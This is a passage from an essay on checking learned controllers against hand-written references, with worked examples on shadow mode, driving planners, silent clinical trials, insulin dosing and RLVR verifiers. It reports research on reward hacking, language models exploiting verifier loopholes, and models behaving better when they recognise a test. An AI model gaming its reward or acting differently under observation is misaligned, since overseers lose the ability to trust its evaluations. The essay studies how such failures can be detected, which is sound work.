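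*From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories*, on AI in reproductive health, recommends deciding in advance how to roll a system back, and suspending it whenever required inputs are missing or performance falls outside set limits. Few hospitals have a standard to take those limits from. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, found that monitoring after launch is widely recommended, but standards for when to act on the results are incomplete.

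### How GitHub replaced its merge code

GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, has documented its use of shadow mode unusually well. Its programs are conventional, so the new version should normally produce exactly the same results as the old one. GitHub's *Scientist* (2015) presents the software library that runs the comparison. For each request, the library runs the old and new code in random order, records both results and running times, and gives the user the old code's result. If the new code crashes, the library logs the crash and the user never notices.

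GitHub's *Move Fast and Fix Things* describes an experiment on merging, the step that combines two people's changes to the same project. The engineers started by comparing the old and new code on 1% of requests. Most of the early mismatches were merges on which the old code timed out and the new code finished. Nearly all the others were in timestamps, because each program read the clock separately, and they disappeared once the engineers passed the same time to both. The engineers then raised the share of requests and spent four days working through the mismatches and slow runs logged overnight.

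Some of the remaining errors were in the old code. In one case it treated a merge with 768 conflicts as clean. It reported the number of conflicts through a channel that keeps only the remainder after division by 256, and 768 is 3 × 256, so it reported zero. In another case the new code reported thousands of conflicts in a trivial merge because it lacked a step for finding the common ancestor of two versions. The team fixed two serious bugs that had been in the old code for years and three major performance problems in the new code. The experiment then ran on every request for 24 hours without a mismatch, and the engineers deleted the old code.

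The library compared tens of millions of merges in total, but that number slightly overstates the evidence for the final version. The early comparisons tested code that the team later changed, so only the merges after the last fix count.

Matching the old code on any number of merges also couldn't show that the new code was correct, because the old code used an outdated method and didn't always behave like the Git software on users' own computers. When GitHub later replaced its merge code again, it reported a steady stream of complaints that the site refused merges that users' own computers handled easily (GitHub, 2023). The first experiment would have counted any merge that both the old and the new program refused as agreement.

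A loose definition of a mismatch can hide errors too. When GitHub rebuilt the search for its issue pages, which handles almost 160 million queries a day, it ran 1% of them through both versions. It first compared the number of results, so two searches that each returned ten issues would have matched even if they had no issues in common.

GitHub uses the library only for code that reads data, because new code that also wrote to the shared database could change what the old code did next. A shadow system for an insulin pump needs a similar precaution. When it calculates how much insulin is still active, it has to use the doses the pump delivered, not the doses it would have chosen.

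### Small errors that build up

That precaution keeps the comparison clean, but it also creates the main weakness of shadow mode. Because the shadow's outputs never affect what happens next, the shadow never encounters the results of its own mistakes.

Suppose the learned controller gives 0.05 units too much insulin every five minutes. For a wearer whose glucose falls by 20 mg/dL per unit, each extra amount lowers it by 1 mg/dL (ignoring the delay before insulin acts). Let *e*<sub>k</sub> be how far glucose has fallen below its proper level after *k* steps. Then

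$$e_{k+1} = a\,e_k + b$$

where *b* is the new error at each step, here 1 mg/dL, and *a* is the share of the existing error that remains after the controller responds to it. If the controller corrects a fifth of the error each time, *a* is 0.8 and the error settles at 5 mg/dL, which is harmless. If it corrects nothing, *a* is 1, and after four hours, or 48 steps, glucose is 48 mg/dL too low. If it responds slightly the wrong way to low readings, so that *a* is 1.02, the error reaches 79 mg/dL. Starting from 120, the wearer would be at 115, 72 or 41, and the last of these is an emergency.

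The shadow log could look the same in all three cases. It would contain a gap of 0.05 units at each step, far below any sensible tolerance, because the rule's doses keep glucose near 120. Engineers could find the bias by averaging the signed differences, since a constant excess doesn't cancel out. But they would learn nothing about *a*, because the controller never receives the low readings that its own doses would have caused.

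### Open-loop and closed-loop driving

Self-driving car researchers have measured how much this matters. An open-loop test is shadow mode on recorded data. At each moment of a recorded drive, a planner (the program that chooses the car's path) proposes a path, and the researchers score how close it is to the human driver's. In a closed-loop test, the simulated car follows the planner's path, so the planner's next input depends on where the car ends up.

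Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, ran both tests on 1,118 scenarios of 15 seconds each in nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of real driving. The simplest planner, the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), is a formula more than twenty years old that accelerates the car towards a target speed unless the car ahead is too close. Their own rule-based planner, PDM-Closed, applies this formula at five target speeds and three positions across the lane, simulates the 15 resulting paths and follows the highest-scoring one. All scores below are out of 100.

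| Planner | Type | Open loop | Closed loop, replayed traffic | Closed loop, reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | Rules | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| PlanCNN | Learned | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| Urban Driver | Learned | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| PDM-Open | Learned | 86 | 50 | 54 |

The open-loop scores ranked the planners in nearly the reverse of the right order. PDM-Open imitated the human driver best, but in one example its small errors accumulated until the car left the road. In the same scenario, IDM lost most of its open-loop score because it chose a different lane from the human, but it drove safely in that lane. An engineer choosing a planner from shadow logs alone could easily have picked PDM-Open.

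The same thing can happen within a single model. Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Benchmark*, further trained a released driving model on a score for its whole planned path. Its open-loop score rose from 0.698 to 0.809, but in closed loop its success rate fell from 82.2% to 78.1% and its collision rate rose from 4.4% to 12.2%. A car follows only the first part of each plan before making a new one. The training score was insensitive to a small speed error in that first part, and the car repeated the error with every new plan.

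The remedy used by Zhu and colleagues suggests a way to get more out of shadow logs. They kept the recorded camera images but updated the car's speed and position as if it had followed the planner's choices. They also rewarded the planner for keeping its first speed changes within the range of human drivers. After this training, the success rate was 95.2%. The method works because a car's view changes little when it strays slightly from its recorded path for a few seconds. Over a longer period, the recorded images would no longer match the car's position. For an insulin controller, engineers could replace the recorded glucose with a simulated value that reflects the effect of the controller's own doses, but the results would then depend on the simulator's equations.

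### Whether rules still beat learned planners

In 2023 rule-based planners led learned ones by a wide margin, but the test may have favored the rule-based planners. The reactive traffic in nuPlan follows IDM, and *Towards learning-based planning (2024)*, from nuPlan's makers, warned that this might give an unfair advantage to a planner built on the same formula. PDM-Closed also scored its candidate paths with a function much like nuPlan's own scoring function.

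*nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replaced the simulated traffic with a model trained on real driving. On a set of hard scenarios, PDM-Closed fell from 75.2 to 67.3, while Diffusion Planner, a learned planner, rose from 68.8 to 75.7. On a random set, PDM-Closed still led, 90.6 to 88.5. The new traffic model uses methods similar to Diffusion Planner's and might favour it in turn, but PlanTF, a different kind of learned planner, gained even more on the hard set.

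By 2026 a purely learned planner was ahead of PDM-Closed even with the original traffic. *TerraZero (2026)* reports that its planner scored 94.2 on the same scenarios with reacting traffic, compared with 92.1 for PDM-Closed. On InterPlan, a harder test with roadworks, crash sites and people stepping into the road, it scored 70.9 and PDM-Closed scored 42. The planner learned entirely by driving in simulation against copies of itself and rule-based traffic, without any human driving to imitate. Its mistakes therefore had consequences during training, which may be part of why it avoids the weakness of the 2023 planners.

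Combining the two kinds of planner has worked about as well on the ordinary scenarios. *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) took one path from PDM-Closed and one from a version of the learned planner FlowDrive, rejected any that would soon cause a collision, and followed the better of those left. The combination also scored 94.2 and had 16 at-fault collisions, compared with 25 for each planner alone. But it scored only 54.1 on InterPlan.

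These tests all give the planner perfect information about the road and the other cars. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) instead runs sixteen textbook planners on the output of UniAD, a neural driving system that works from camera images. Nine of them scored higher than UniAD's own learned planner, which scored 32.0 out of 100. The best of the nine scored 41.8, but a newer learned system scored 44.9 on the same scenarios. The open-loop ranking was misleading here too, since the textbook planner that came closest to the human drivers' paths scored only 34.9 in closed loop.

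A hand-written planner is still a respectable reference for driving, but we can no longer safely assume that it drives better than the learned planner it checks.

### How much a clean record proves

Even in a task without feedback, a shadow run with no harmful cases may show less than it seems to. Suppose each trial has the same chance *p* of a harmful output, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no harm in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup>. To find the largest *p* that a clean record leaves plausible, set this equal to 5%:

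$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 10,000 trials without harm, engineers can be 95% confident that the rate of harm is below 3 in 10,000. To get below one in a million, they need about three million harmless trials. At one trial per meal and three meals a day, that would take one wearer more than 2,700 years, or a thousand wearers almost three years. A single harmful case raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*, where *n* is the number of trials, so they would then need about 4.7 million trials.

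These figures are optimistic because they assume that somebody recognises every harmful output, even though the harm is hypothetical in shadow mode, where the pump never delivers the dose. If the reference flags only 8 in 10 harmful doses and nobody looks at the rest, a record without a harmful flag gives a limit of 3/(0.8*n*), and engineers need 3.75 million meals to bring that limit down to one in a million. The meals also have to resemble later use. Ten thousand meals from ten wearers provide much less evidence than ten thousand from different people, and engineers have to restart the count if they retrain the controller.

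### Silent trials in hospitals

Clinical trials in shadow mode are usually far smaller than this. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* defines silent evaluation as testing a model on new patients in its intended setting without affecting their care. According to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), the review found huge variation in how researchers run these trials and what they measure, and little guidance on running them.

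*Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a test at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London of a model that predicts how long children with heart conditions will stay. For six months in 2024, the model made a prediction at each of 1,052 admissions, and researchers stored the predictions where clinicians couldn't see them. They then compared the predictions with the real lengths of stay. Even if none had been dangerously wrong, the 3/*n* rule would only put the rate of such errors below about 1 in 350.

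Performance often drops when a model moves from old records to live ones. *From prediction to practice* reports a 13-month silent test of a model that predicts which patients will miss an MRI scan, covering 5,882 appointments. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking, the model scored 0.61, down from 0.65 in earlier validation, partly because the data had drifted. Prostate scans, for example, had grown from 2–3% of appointments in the training data to 5%. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* reports a three-month run in 2025 of software that searches clinical notes for side effects of cancer immunotherapy. The software also did worse than it had on past records, and its severity grades matched those of human reviewers in 62% of 884 notes.

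None of these three trials used a hand-written reference. The researchers could check the models against real outcomes or human judgement, which is better evidence than agreement with a rule. Checking against outcomes works for hospital stays and missed scans because a hidden prediction doesn't affect what happens. Once staff start phoning patients predicted to miss a scan, more of them will turn up, and correct predictions will look wrong.

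The choice of measure also matters. *Validation is not enough* followed clinical AI systems after launch and found that two of them still ranked patients by risk about as well as before, although their risk estimates had already drifted. Suppose a model gives a 20% risk to patients whose real risk has fallen to 10%. If the hospital sends an alert at 15%, all of these patients trigger one needlessly, but a score based only on ranking would not change.

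*A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* points out that the length of a silent trial should depend on how common the outcome is and how far ahead the model predicts. A model that predicts death within six months can't be fully checked on any group of patients until six months after its predictions. Waiting for very rare cases is impractical, so it makes more sense to create them. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* requires tests on difficult inputs, such as scans distorted by metal implants, before a model leaves shadow mode. After that, researchers still have to find out whether clinicians understand the model's advice and whether patients do better with it. *AI as an intervention* therefore treats silent trials as preparation for randomised trials, which are expensive.

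### Tesla's account

A large fleet of cars could collect three million trials quickly. Since 2016, Tesla has described a shadow mode in which its driving software runs in customers' cars while a person drives, and records when it would have acted differently. The reference here is the driver, not a hand-written program. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, suggested that such records could eventually help persuade regulators that the software was safer than a human driver.

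In 2019 Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, described a network that predicts when a car in the next lane is about to cut in. Tesla trained it on examples from the fleet, ran it in shadow mode and collected the cases it got wrong as new training data. The company didn't let the network's predictions affect how the car drove until later. Cut-ins suit this method well because the recording shows whether the other car moved over.

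These descriptions come from Tesla and omit disagreement rates, the rules for choosing which cases to upload, and the results of reviews, so outsiders can't tell how many faults shadow mode finds or misses. US regulators have investigated crashes in which Tesla's driver assistance was switched on, but those investigations concern the software in use and don't validate the earlier shadow comparisons. Musk's argument to regulators also has the problem that the nuPlan scores exposed. In shadow mode, the human driver keeps returning the car to a sensible position, so even billions of miles of records wouldn't show where the software's own steering would have taken it.

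## Whether comparison with a baseline reveals a wrong objective

### A car that never merges

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, includes a simple example of a learned system with a wrong objective. They simulated cars joining a highway from an on-ramp. A trained network controlled a few of the cars, and the rest followed the Intelligent Driver Model, the car-following formula from the nuPlan tests. The network set the acceleration of each of its cars based on the position and speed of that car and of the ones directly ahead and behind. The intended goal was short journeys for everyone, but the reward was average speed.

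Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp and left them there. Suppose there are 20 cars on the highway and one on the ramp. If merging slows everyone to 25 metres per second, the average speed is 25. If the ramp car stays where it is and the others drive at 30, the average rises to (20 × 30 + 0)/21, or about 28.6, so the network earns more reward even though the people in the stopped car never arrive.

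The change from merging to stopping came suddenly as the networks grew. Pan and colleagues tried nine flawed rewards across four simulated tasks. Five led to policies that did badly at the intended goal, and in four of those five the behaviour changed abruptly at a certain network size. A comparison that shows no problem with one controller therefore gives little assurance about a larger one trained on the same reward.

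A hand-written driver in the ramp car would eventually join the traffic, so we might expect a comparison to reveal the stopped car easily. Pan and colleagues ran a similar test.

### A detection test with trusted policies

A policy is anything that maps situations to actions, such as a network that chooses accelerations. The researchers trained policies of many sizes on two traffic tasks and on a simulated epidemic, where the policy tightens or relaxes social distancing. One researcher labelled each policy acceptable or problematic by how well it met the true goal, and they dropped the ambiguous policies.

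The detectors had no access to the true goal. Each had only the unknown policy and a trusted one that people had found acceptable, though not the best possible. They worked as follows:

1. Run the unknown policy in the simulator, five times for traffic and 32 times for the epidemic.
2. At regular intervals, take the situation it has reached and calculate how likely each policy is to choose each possible action there.
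3. Measure the distance between the two sets of probabilities, using either the Jensen-Shannon divergence or the Hellinger distance. Both are zero when the probabilities match.
4. Turn the distances from the whole run into one score, either their mean or their range.

The table gives each detector's AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen problematic policy scores higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing would give an AUROC of 50%.

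| Task and flaw in the reward | Policies (problematic) | Mean Jensen-Shannon (%) | Mean Hellinger (%) | Range of Hellinger (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, goals weighted wrongly | 10 (7) | 81.0 | 81.0 | 76.2 |
| Merging, speed measured only near the merge | 16 (9) | 74.6 | 74.6 | 57.1 |
| Merging, speed in place of journey time | 23 (7) | 52.7 | 55.4 | 71.4 |
| Bottleneck, goals weighted wrongly | 12 (9) | 88.9 | 88.9 | 74.1 |
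| Epidemic, political cost ignored | 13 (6) | 45.2 | 59.5 | 88.1 |

The results range from 45.2%, slightly worse than guessing, to 88.9%. Every detector fell below 60% on at least one task, and the best detector on one task could be the worst on another. Engineers would have trouble choosing a detector, because the best choice depends on a flaw they don't yet know about.

The sample is also small. The epidemic task had 6 problematic policies and 7 acceptable ones, which makes 42 pairs, so 45.2% means the detector ranked 19 pairs correctly. Reversing the ranking of one pair would change the figure by 2.4 points.

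On the task with the stopped cars, both detectors that used a mean did little better than chance. This may be because they compared the two policies only in situations the unknown policy had already reached. Once a car is standing on the ramp with fast traffic passing, the trusted policy might also wait at many moments, and averaging over these would dilute the difference between the policies at the few moments when it would go. The detector that used the range scored better, which fits this explanation, but Pan and colleagues didn't test it.

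The trusted policies in this test were small or medium-sized learned networks, so the results apply to hand-written references only by analogy. For the task with the stopped cars, the trusted network had a single hidden layer of four units. A hand-written driver would not have learned from the flawed reward, which should make it a better check. But it might drive differently from any trained network, and then acceptable policies would get high scores too. It would also need a different measure of distance, because it outputs a single acceleration, and both distances reach their maximum whenever one policy always picks a single value and the other spreads its choices smoothly over a range.

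### Reward hacking relative to a base policy

In the detection test, a person decided which policies counted as problematic. Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking in a way that uses a base policy as the dividing line. They first require the proxy reward to have a positive correlation, *r*, with the true reward across the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. Reward hacking then means that a policy π trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy:

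$$J(\pi, R) < J(\pi_{\text{base}}, R)$$

Here *R* is the true reward, and *J* is its average over a run, with later rewards counting for less. The correlation requirement excludes rewards nobody would choose as a proxy, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. The threshold is practical because designers whose trained policy falls below it would have done better to keep the base policy. A mediocre policy that beats the base policy doesn't count as reward hacking.

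Average speed is a sensible proxy for short journeys when people drive normally, since fast traffic usually means short journeys. But the correlation depends on whose driving supplies the data. Laidlaw and colleagues found a positive correlation between the two goals under a base policy modelled on human drivers, whereas Pan and colleagues had earlier found a negative one under the networks they trained. Designers could therefore check a reward carefully against the reference's behaviour and still have it fail once training leads to different behaviour.

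None of the base policies was itself a hand-written program. For traffic, Laidlaw and colleagues recorded how the Intelligent Driver Model drove and trained a network to imitate it. For insulin, they did the same with a PID controller, a classical formula that responds to the current glucose error, its sum over time and its rate of change. The epidemic policy imitated a mixture of hand-specified strategies and ones that governments had used. The other two tasks used a fine-tuned language model and a network trained on the true reward, with some random moves added.

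The definition also requires someone to know the true reward. A simulator can calculate it, but for a real patient, engineers have only partial measures, such as time in the target range.

### A lower bound on the true reward

Staying near the base policy gives some protection against a bad proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

$$\Delta_{\text{true}} \ge \frac{\Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}}{r}$$

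Here Δ<sub>true</sub> is the new policy's improvement over the base policy in true reward, and Δ<sub>proxy</sub> is its improvement in the proxy, which engineers can measure. Both are in standard deviations of the reward under the base policy. The square root is a penalty for behaving differently from the base policy, and it is smaller when the proxy and the true reward are closely correlated. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how much the new policy's situations and actions differ from the base policy's:

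$$\chi^2 = \sum_{s,a} \frac{\big(\mu_\pi(s,a)-\mu_{\text{base}}(s,a)\big)^2}{\mu_{\text{base}}(s,a)}$$

where μ(s, a) is the share of time a policy spends in situation *s* taking action *a*, again with later steps counting for less.

Suppose *r* is 0.8 and a new insulin controller improves the proxy by 0.8 standard deviations. Glucose is above 300 mg/dL 1% of the time under the base policy and 10% of the time under the new one. If the policies differ in no other way, χ² is 0.09²/0.01 + 0.09²/0.99, or about 0.82. The penalty is then 0.54, and the true reward must have improved by at least (0.8 − 0.54)/0.8 = 0.32 standard deviations. But if glucose had been that high only 0.1% of the time under the base policy, χ² would be 9.8 and the lower limit would be −1.35, so the controller might still be better but could also be much worse without contradicting the theorem.

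The correlation gives little information about situations that the base policy rarely reaches. If the new policy reaches a situation that never occurs under the base policy, the theorem doesn't apply. Engineers also need a value for *r*, which they can't calculate without the true reward. They could perhaps estimate it by asking clinicians to score a sample of the base policy's decisions.

### Similar doses and different glucose levels

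Laidlaw and colleagues turned this bound into a training method. A second network learns to distinguish the new policy's situations and actions from the base policy's, and training subtracts a penalty where the two differ. They compared this with the simpler penalty common in language-model training, which depends only on how differently the two policies would act in the same situation. The table shows the median true reward from five training runs, in thousands. Numbers nearer zero are better.

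| Policy | Traffic | Insulin dosing |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −72.6 |
| Trained on the proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −599.0 |
| Trained on the proxy, penalty on actions | −1.29 | −74.8 |
| Trained on the proxy, penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −43.4 |

In traffic control, the penalty on actions worked nearly as well as the broader penalty. In insulin dosing, it prevented the disaster but left the patient slightly worse off than the base policy did. There, the broader penalty achieved most of the improvement that came from training on the true reward.

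Insulin dosing is harder because small differences in action can add up. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty based only on actions can guarantee an improvement in every task. Their proof uses an example in which a policy can slip from a good situation into a bad one and never return. If the base policy has a 1% chance of slipping at each step and the new policy has a 2% chance, the difference looks trivial in a comparison of single decisions. After 50 steps, however, the base policy has slipped in 40% of runs and the new policy in 64%.

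For a language model that writes one answer to one prompt, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent. Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ for models that use tools or act over many turns.

The figures in the table use the best strength for each penalty, which the researchers found by scoring policies on the true reward. Performance depends heavily on the strength. In insulin dosing, five times the best strength gave −113.3, well below the base policy, and a twentieth of it gave −164.0. Designers who don't know the true reward would have to choose the strength in some other way.

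This method constrains a policy during training rather than monitoring it. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't test whether engineers could use the distance to identify a bad policy after training.

The results suggest that it would be useful for a monitor to compare the glucose levels that follow the doses as well as the doses themselves. Engineers could get the glucose levels the rule usually produces from old records or a simulator. A rise from 1% to 10% in the time spent above 300 mg/dL would be obvious, even if every dose had looked ordinary.

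### Planning for the worst correlated reward

The bound applies to any true reward with the right correlation, but the training method still uses one particular proxy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) considers every reward that has correlation *r* with the proxy under the base policy, and trains a policy to maximize its worst-case performance across these rewards.

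Liu and colleagues score this worst case on a scale where the base policy gets zero and one unit is a standard deviation. In insulin dosing, the earlier method scored −27.54 and the new one −1.71. Part of the gain came from training the second network for longer, since that change alone raised the earlier method's score to −8.79. The better score is unsurprising, because they trained their policies to maximise this worst case.

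The two methods scored almost the same on the patient's actual health, at −49.7 thousand for the earlier method and −48.2 thousand for the new one, compared with −79.7 thousand for the base policy. These figures come from separate runs and don't exactly match the scale of the table above. In traffic, the new method did somewhat worse than the earlier one on the true reward. The new method gives designers more protection if they are badly wrong about the true reward, but no clear benefit if the proxy was reasonably good.

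The traffic results also showed that the earlier method did not fully keep its policies out of situations that the base policy never reached. The policies spent about 0.04% of their time in such situations, although the penalty for this should have been extremely large. Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to the second network, which had too little training to recognise these situations. In insulin dosing, the network detected no such situations for any policy, but they caution that it may have missed them. The base policy provides no evidence about the true reward in these situations, so that reward could be arbitrarily bad.

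### Wrong objectives that cause no disagreement

All of these methods need a measurable difference between the learned system and the baseline. Sometimes there isn't one. Let *f*(*x*) be the dosing rule's output, *g*(*x*) the controller's, τ the tolerance and *C* the set of inputs that the rule covers. A live comparison raises no alarm as long as

$$|g(x)-f(x)| \le \tau \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in } C$$

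Many different controllers can stay within half a unit of the rule's insulin dose wherever the rule gives one. One could differ from the rule by small random amounts. Another could give 0.4 units too little at every meal because its developers had rewarded it for saving insulin. A third could match the rule exactly except after exercise, where the rule has no usable answer, and choose the cheapest dose there. If engineers log only the alarms triggered by larger differences, all three logs will be empty.

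Engineers could catch some of these controllers by keeping a fuller log. If they record the doses, they can average the signed differences and find the missing 0.4 units. But no analysis of the comparison will reveal what is wrong after exercise, because they have nothing to compare those doses with. Similarly, the collision monitor in Tsai and Hariri's driving tests missed skipped checkpoints because it had no rule about them.

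An empty log limits how far any covered dose can be from the rule's, but whether that prevents harm depends on how often the controller acts. Suppose a wearer is at the target of 120 mg/dL with no meal coming, so the rule outputs zero, but the controller gives 0.4 units every five minutes. As insulin builds up, the rule's calculation goes negative, but its output can't go below zero, so the gap stays at 0.4 units and no alarm sounds. After an hour the wearer has received 4.8 units, enough to lower glucose by 96 mg/dL to 24 mg/dL, which could be fatal. A half-unit tolerance that is harmless for one meal is far too loose for a pump that doses twelve times an hour.

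*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) makes a related argument that applies when the comparison is part of training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program called a verifier checks a language model's answers against known solutions or runs its code on tests. The model earns a reward of 1 for an answer that passes and 0 for one that fails. A hand-written reference could also serve as a verifier if a dose passed whenever it was within the tolerance.

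Moya and colleagues ask whether anyone could use the training record to detect wrong answers that the verifier accepted. They take this record to include every prompt, answer and reward, as well as the model's parameters. They assume that the verifier and the mix of prompts stay fixed, that the verifier never rejects a correct answer, and that nothing else in the record depends on whether an answer is correct.

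The proof compares two worlds with the same verifier. In one, every accepted answer is correct, and in the other, some are wrong. Training starts from the same model in both, with the same random choices, so the model gives the same first answer, receives the same reward and changes in the same way. The same is true of every later step, so the two training records are identical. Any alarm based on the record must therefore sound in both worlds or in neither, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.

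Knowing that some accepted answers are wrong doesn't help identify which ones. For any accepted answer, there is a possible world in which a monitor's verdict on it is wrong at least half the time. Moya and colleagues also prove that no adjustment to training based only on this record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without risking the loss of correct answers.

The assumption that the verifier never rejects a correct answer fails for the dosing rule, which would reject a good dose after a run. Dropping this assumption doesn't help the monitor, because it then has more possible worlds to distinguish. The assumption that there is no other evidence matters much more. As Moya and colleagues point out, knowledge of the task can rule some worlds out, and a particular monitor may work well on a particular task. For insulin, engineers have later glucose readings and know a lot about physiology.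 The result means that they have to use such evidence, because more comparisons with the same reference and tolerance can't settle whether the objective is wrong.

### How far random audits help

An obvious reply is to check some of the accepted answers properly. Moya and colleagues tried this with a small language model that had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the last two digits right and the earlier ones wrong, so the model could pass by copying the hint. The researchers first trained the model on a mixture of correct, copied and failing answers, then rewarded it for passing the verifier.

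After 20 rounds of this training, 99.4% of the model's answers to new prompts passed, but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers then repeated the training, this time auditing accepted answers for correctness and adjusting the model to make the errors they found less likely. The final answers were correct 97.2% of the time when they audited every accepted answer, and 95.2% of the time when they audited a randomly chosen quarter.

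Partial checking had a large effect here, but the task made this easier. The researchers had planted an easy way to cheat, so the errors were common and similar, and correcting some of them taught the model to avoid the rest. The proof behind the method assumes that audits cover all the accepted errors that occur. Rare and varied errors would be harder to correct. By the 3/*n* rule, if one accepted dose in 100,000 is harmful, engineers need about 300,000 random audits for a 95% chance of including a harmful dose.

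Each audit also has to use information that the reference lacks, such as the exercise log or the cost of treatment, because a clinician who only repeats the rule's calculation adds no new information.

### When the check becomes a target

If a system earns a reward for matching its reference, training can push it toward the reference's gaps, much as a penalty for triggering a fallback can. Moya and colleagues give a simple example with one prompt and three possible answers, one correct, one wrong but accepted, and one rejected. If *p*<sub>G</sub> and *p*<sub>H</sub> are the probabilities of the correct answer and the accepted error, then under an idealised form of training

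$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_H}{p_G} = (1-p_G-p_H)(p_H-p_G)$$

If the model already produces a wrong answer that the verifier accepts more often than it produces the correct one, training widens the gap. The verifier rewards both answers equally, but the wrong one appears more often, so training reinforces it more often. The gap grows more slowly as the model stops producing answers that the verifier rejects, but nothing in the reward reverses it.

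Larger models don't follow this formula exactly, and the outcome depends on which kinds of answer resemble each other. In another simulation by Moya and colleagues, correctness fell throughout training when half of the accepted answers were wrong at the start. When 30% were wrong, it rose for a while and then fell, and when 10% were wrong, it kept rising. The 30% case is the most worrying for engineers who stop auditing after a good start, because they would miss the later fall.

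Models have also found loopholes that nobody planted. Moya and colleagues describe work by Helff and others on tasks in which a language model must infer a general rule from labelled examples. Models trained with a verifier often skipped the rule and listed the label of each example. These answers passed because the verifier checked only whether the labels matched. They agreed perfectly with the reference on the given examples but contained no rule to apply to new ones.

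Adding a detector to the reward doesn't remove this problem. Pan and colleagues suggest that designers could use one in training to discourage unwanted behaviour, but warn that training would then optimise the policy against the detector, so the detector would have to be hard to fool. Choosing between trained systems creates a milder form of the same pressure, even if the reference isn't part of the reward. If engineers train 50 controllers and release the one with the fewest disagreements, they may pick a better controller, or one whose faults happen not to show up in the comparison. They can reduce this risk by keeping a second reference, written by someone else, that they don't use in training or in choosing between versions.

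### Systems that recognise a test

A comparison before release is informative only if the learned system behaves the same way afterwards. Large language models can often tell a test from ordinary use, and some behave better when they recognize a test. An insulin controller is far simpler, but it could also respond differently to test inputs, even without understanding what a test is. For example, if meals in the simulator always occur exactly on the hour, training could produce a controller that doses well at those times and badly at others.

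A system can recognise a test from very little information. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected official emissions tests from signals such as steering wheel position, and fully reduced emissions only during those tests. People wrote that software deliberately, and the cars passed for years. Researchers discovered the discrepancy by measuring emissions on ordinary roads.

Engineers can make it harder for a learned controller to behave well only when it is being checked by running the reference on live inputs without giving the controller any sign of the comparison. Before release, they can also replay recorded live inputs and check whether the disagreement rate differs from the rate on simulated ones. A large difference might only mean that the simulator is unrealistic, but it would still be a reason not to rely on the simulated results. Hiding the comparison doesn't help with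 a controller that always stays within the allowed tolerance of the reference's output, or one that does its harm where the reference has no answer.

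## When the learned system becomes better than its reference

Engineers usually trust the hand-written reference more than the learned system at first, so they treat a disagreement as a sign that the learned system may be wrong. If the learned system keeps improving, most disagreements will eventually be caused by mistakes in the reference.

### Who is wrong when the programs disagree

Suppose both programs answer yes or no, so exactly one is right whenever they disagree, and suppose they are never wrong on the same input. If the learned system's error rate is ℓ and the reference's is *e*, they disagree on a share ℓ + *e* of inputs. The reference is wrong in this share of the disagreements:

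$$\frac{e}{\ell + e}$$

The table keeps the reference's error rate at 4% while the learned system's falls from 5% to 0.5%.

| Learned system's error rate (%) | Disagreement rate (%) | Disagreements in which the reference is wrong (%) | Disagreements per learned-system error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9 | 44 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 8 | 50 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 67 | 3 |
| 1 | 5 | 80 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 89 | 9 |

In the last row, 10,000 inputs produce 450 disagreements, of which 400 are the reference's errors and 50 are the learned system's. The comparison still flags all 50, but a reviewer who keeps finding that the reference was wrong, as it is in eight of every nine disagreements, may not check the remaining cases carefully.

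In practice the comparison would probably catch fewer, because the errors that remain after years of improvement tend to be on inputs that are hard for any method. If the reference is also wrong on 25 of the 50, the comparison flags only the other 25, along with 375 errors by the reference, so the reference is wrong in 94% of disagreements.

A rule that always uses the reference's answer when the programs disagree also becomes harmful. Since the answers are the same when the programs agree, the final answer is always the reference's, and the error rate is 4%. That was an improvement when the learned system was wrong 5% of the time, but it is eight times the learned system's error rate now, which is 0.5%.

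Drift also becomes harder to detect. If the learned system's error rate doubles from 0.5% to 1%, the disagreement rate rises only from 4.5% to 5%, and a small decline in the reference's accuracy could cause the same rise. The earlier bound on error rates helps little, since it places the learned system's error anywhere between 0.5% and 8.5%.

All of this assumes that the learned system has become better at what engineers want, not just at earning its proxy reward. If they are wrong about that, they will dismiss the disagreements with the reference that could have revealed the mistake.

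### Weather forecasting at ECMWF and NOAA

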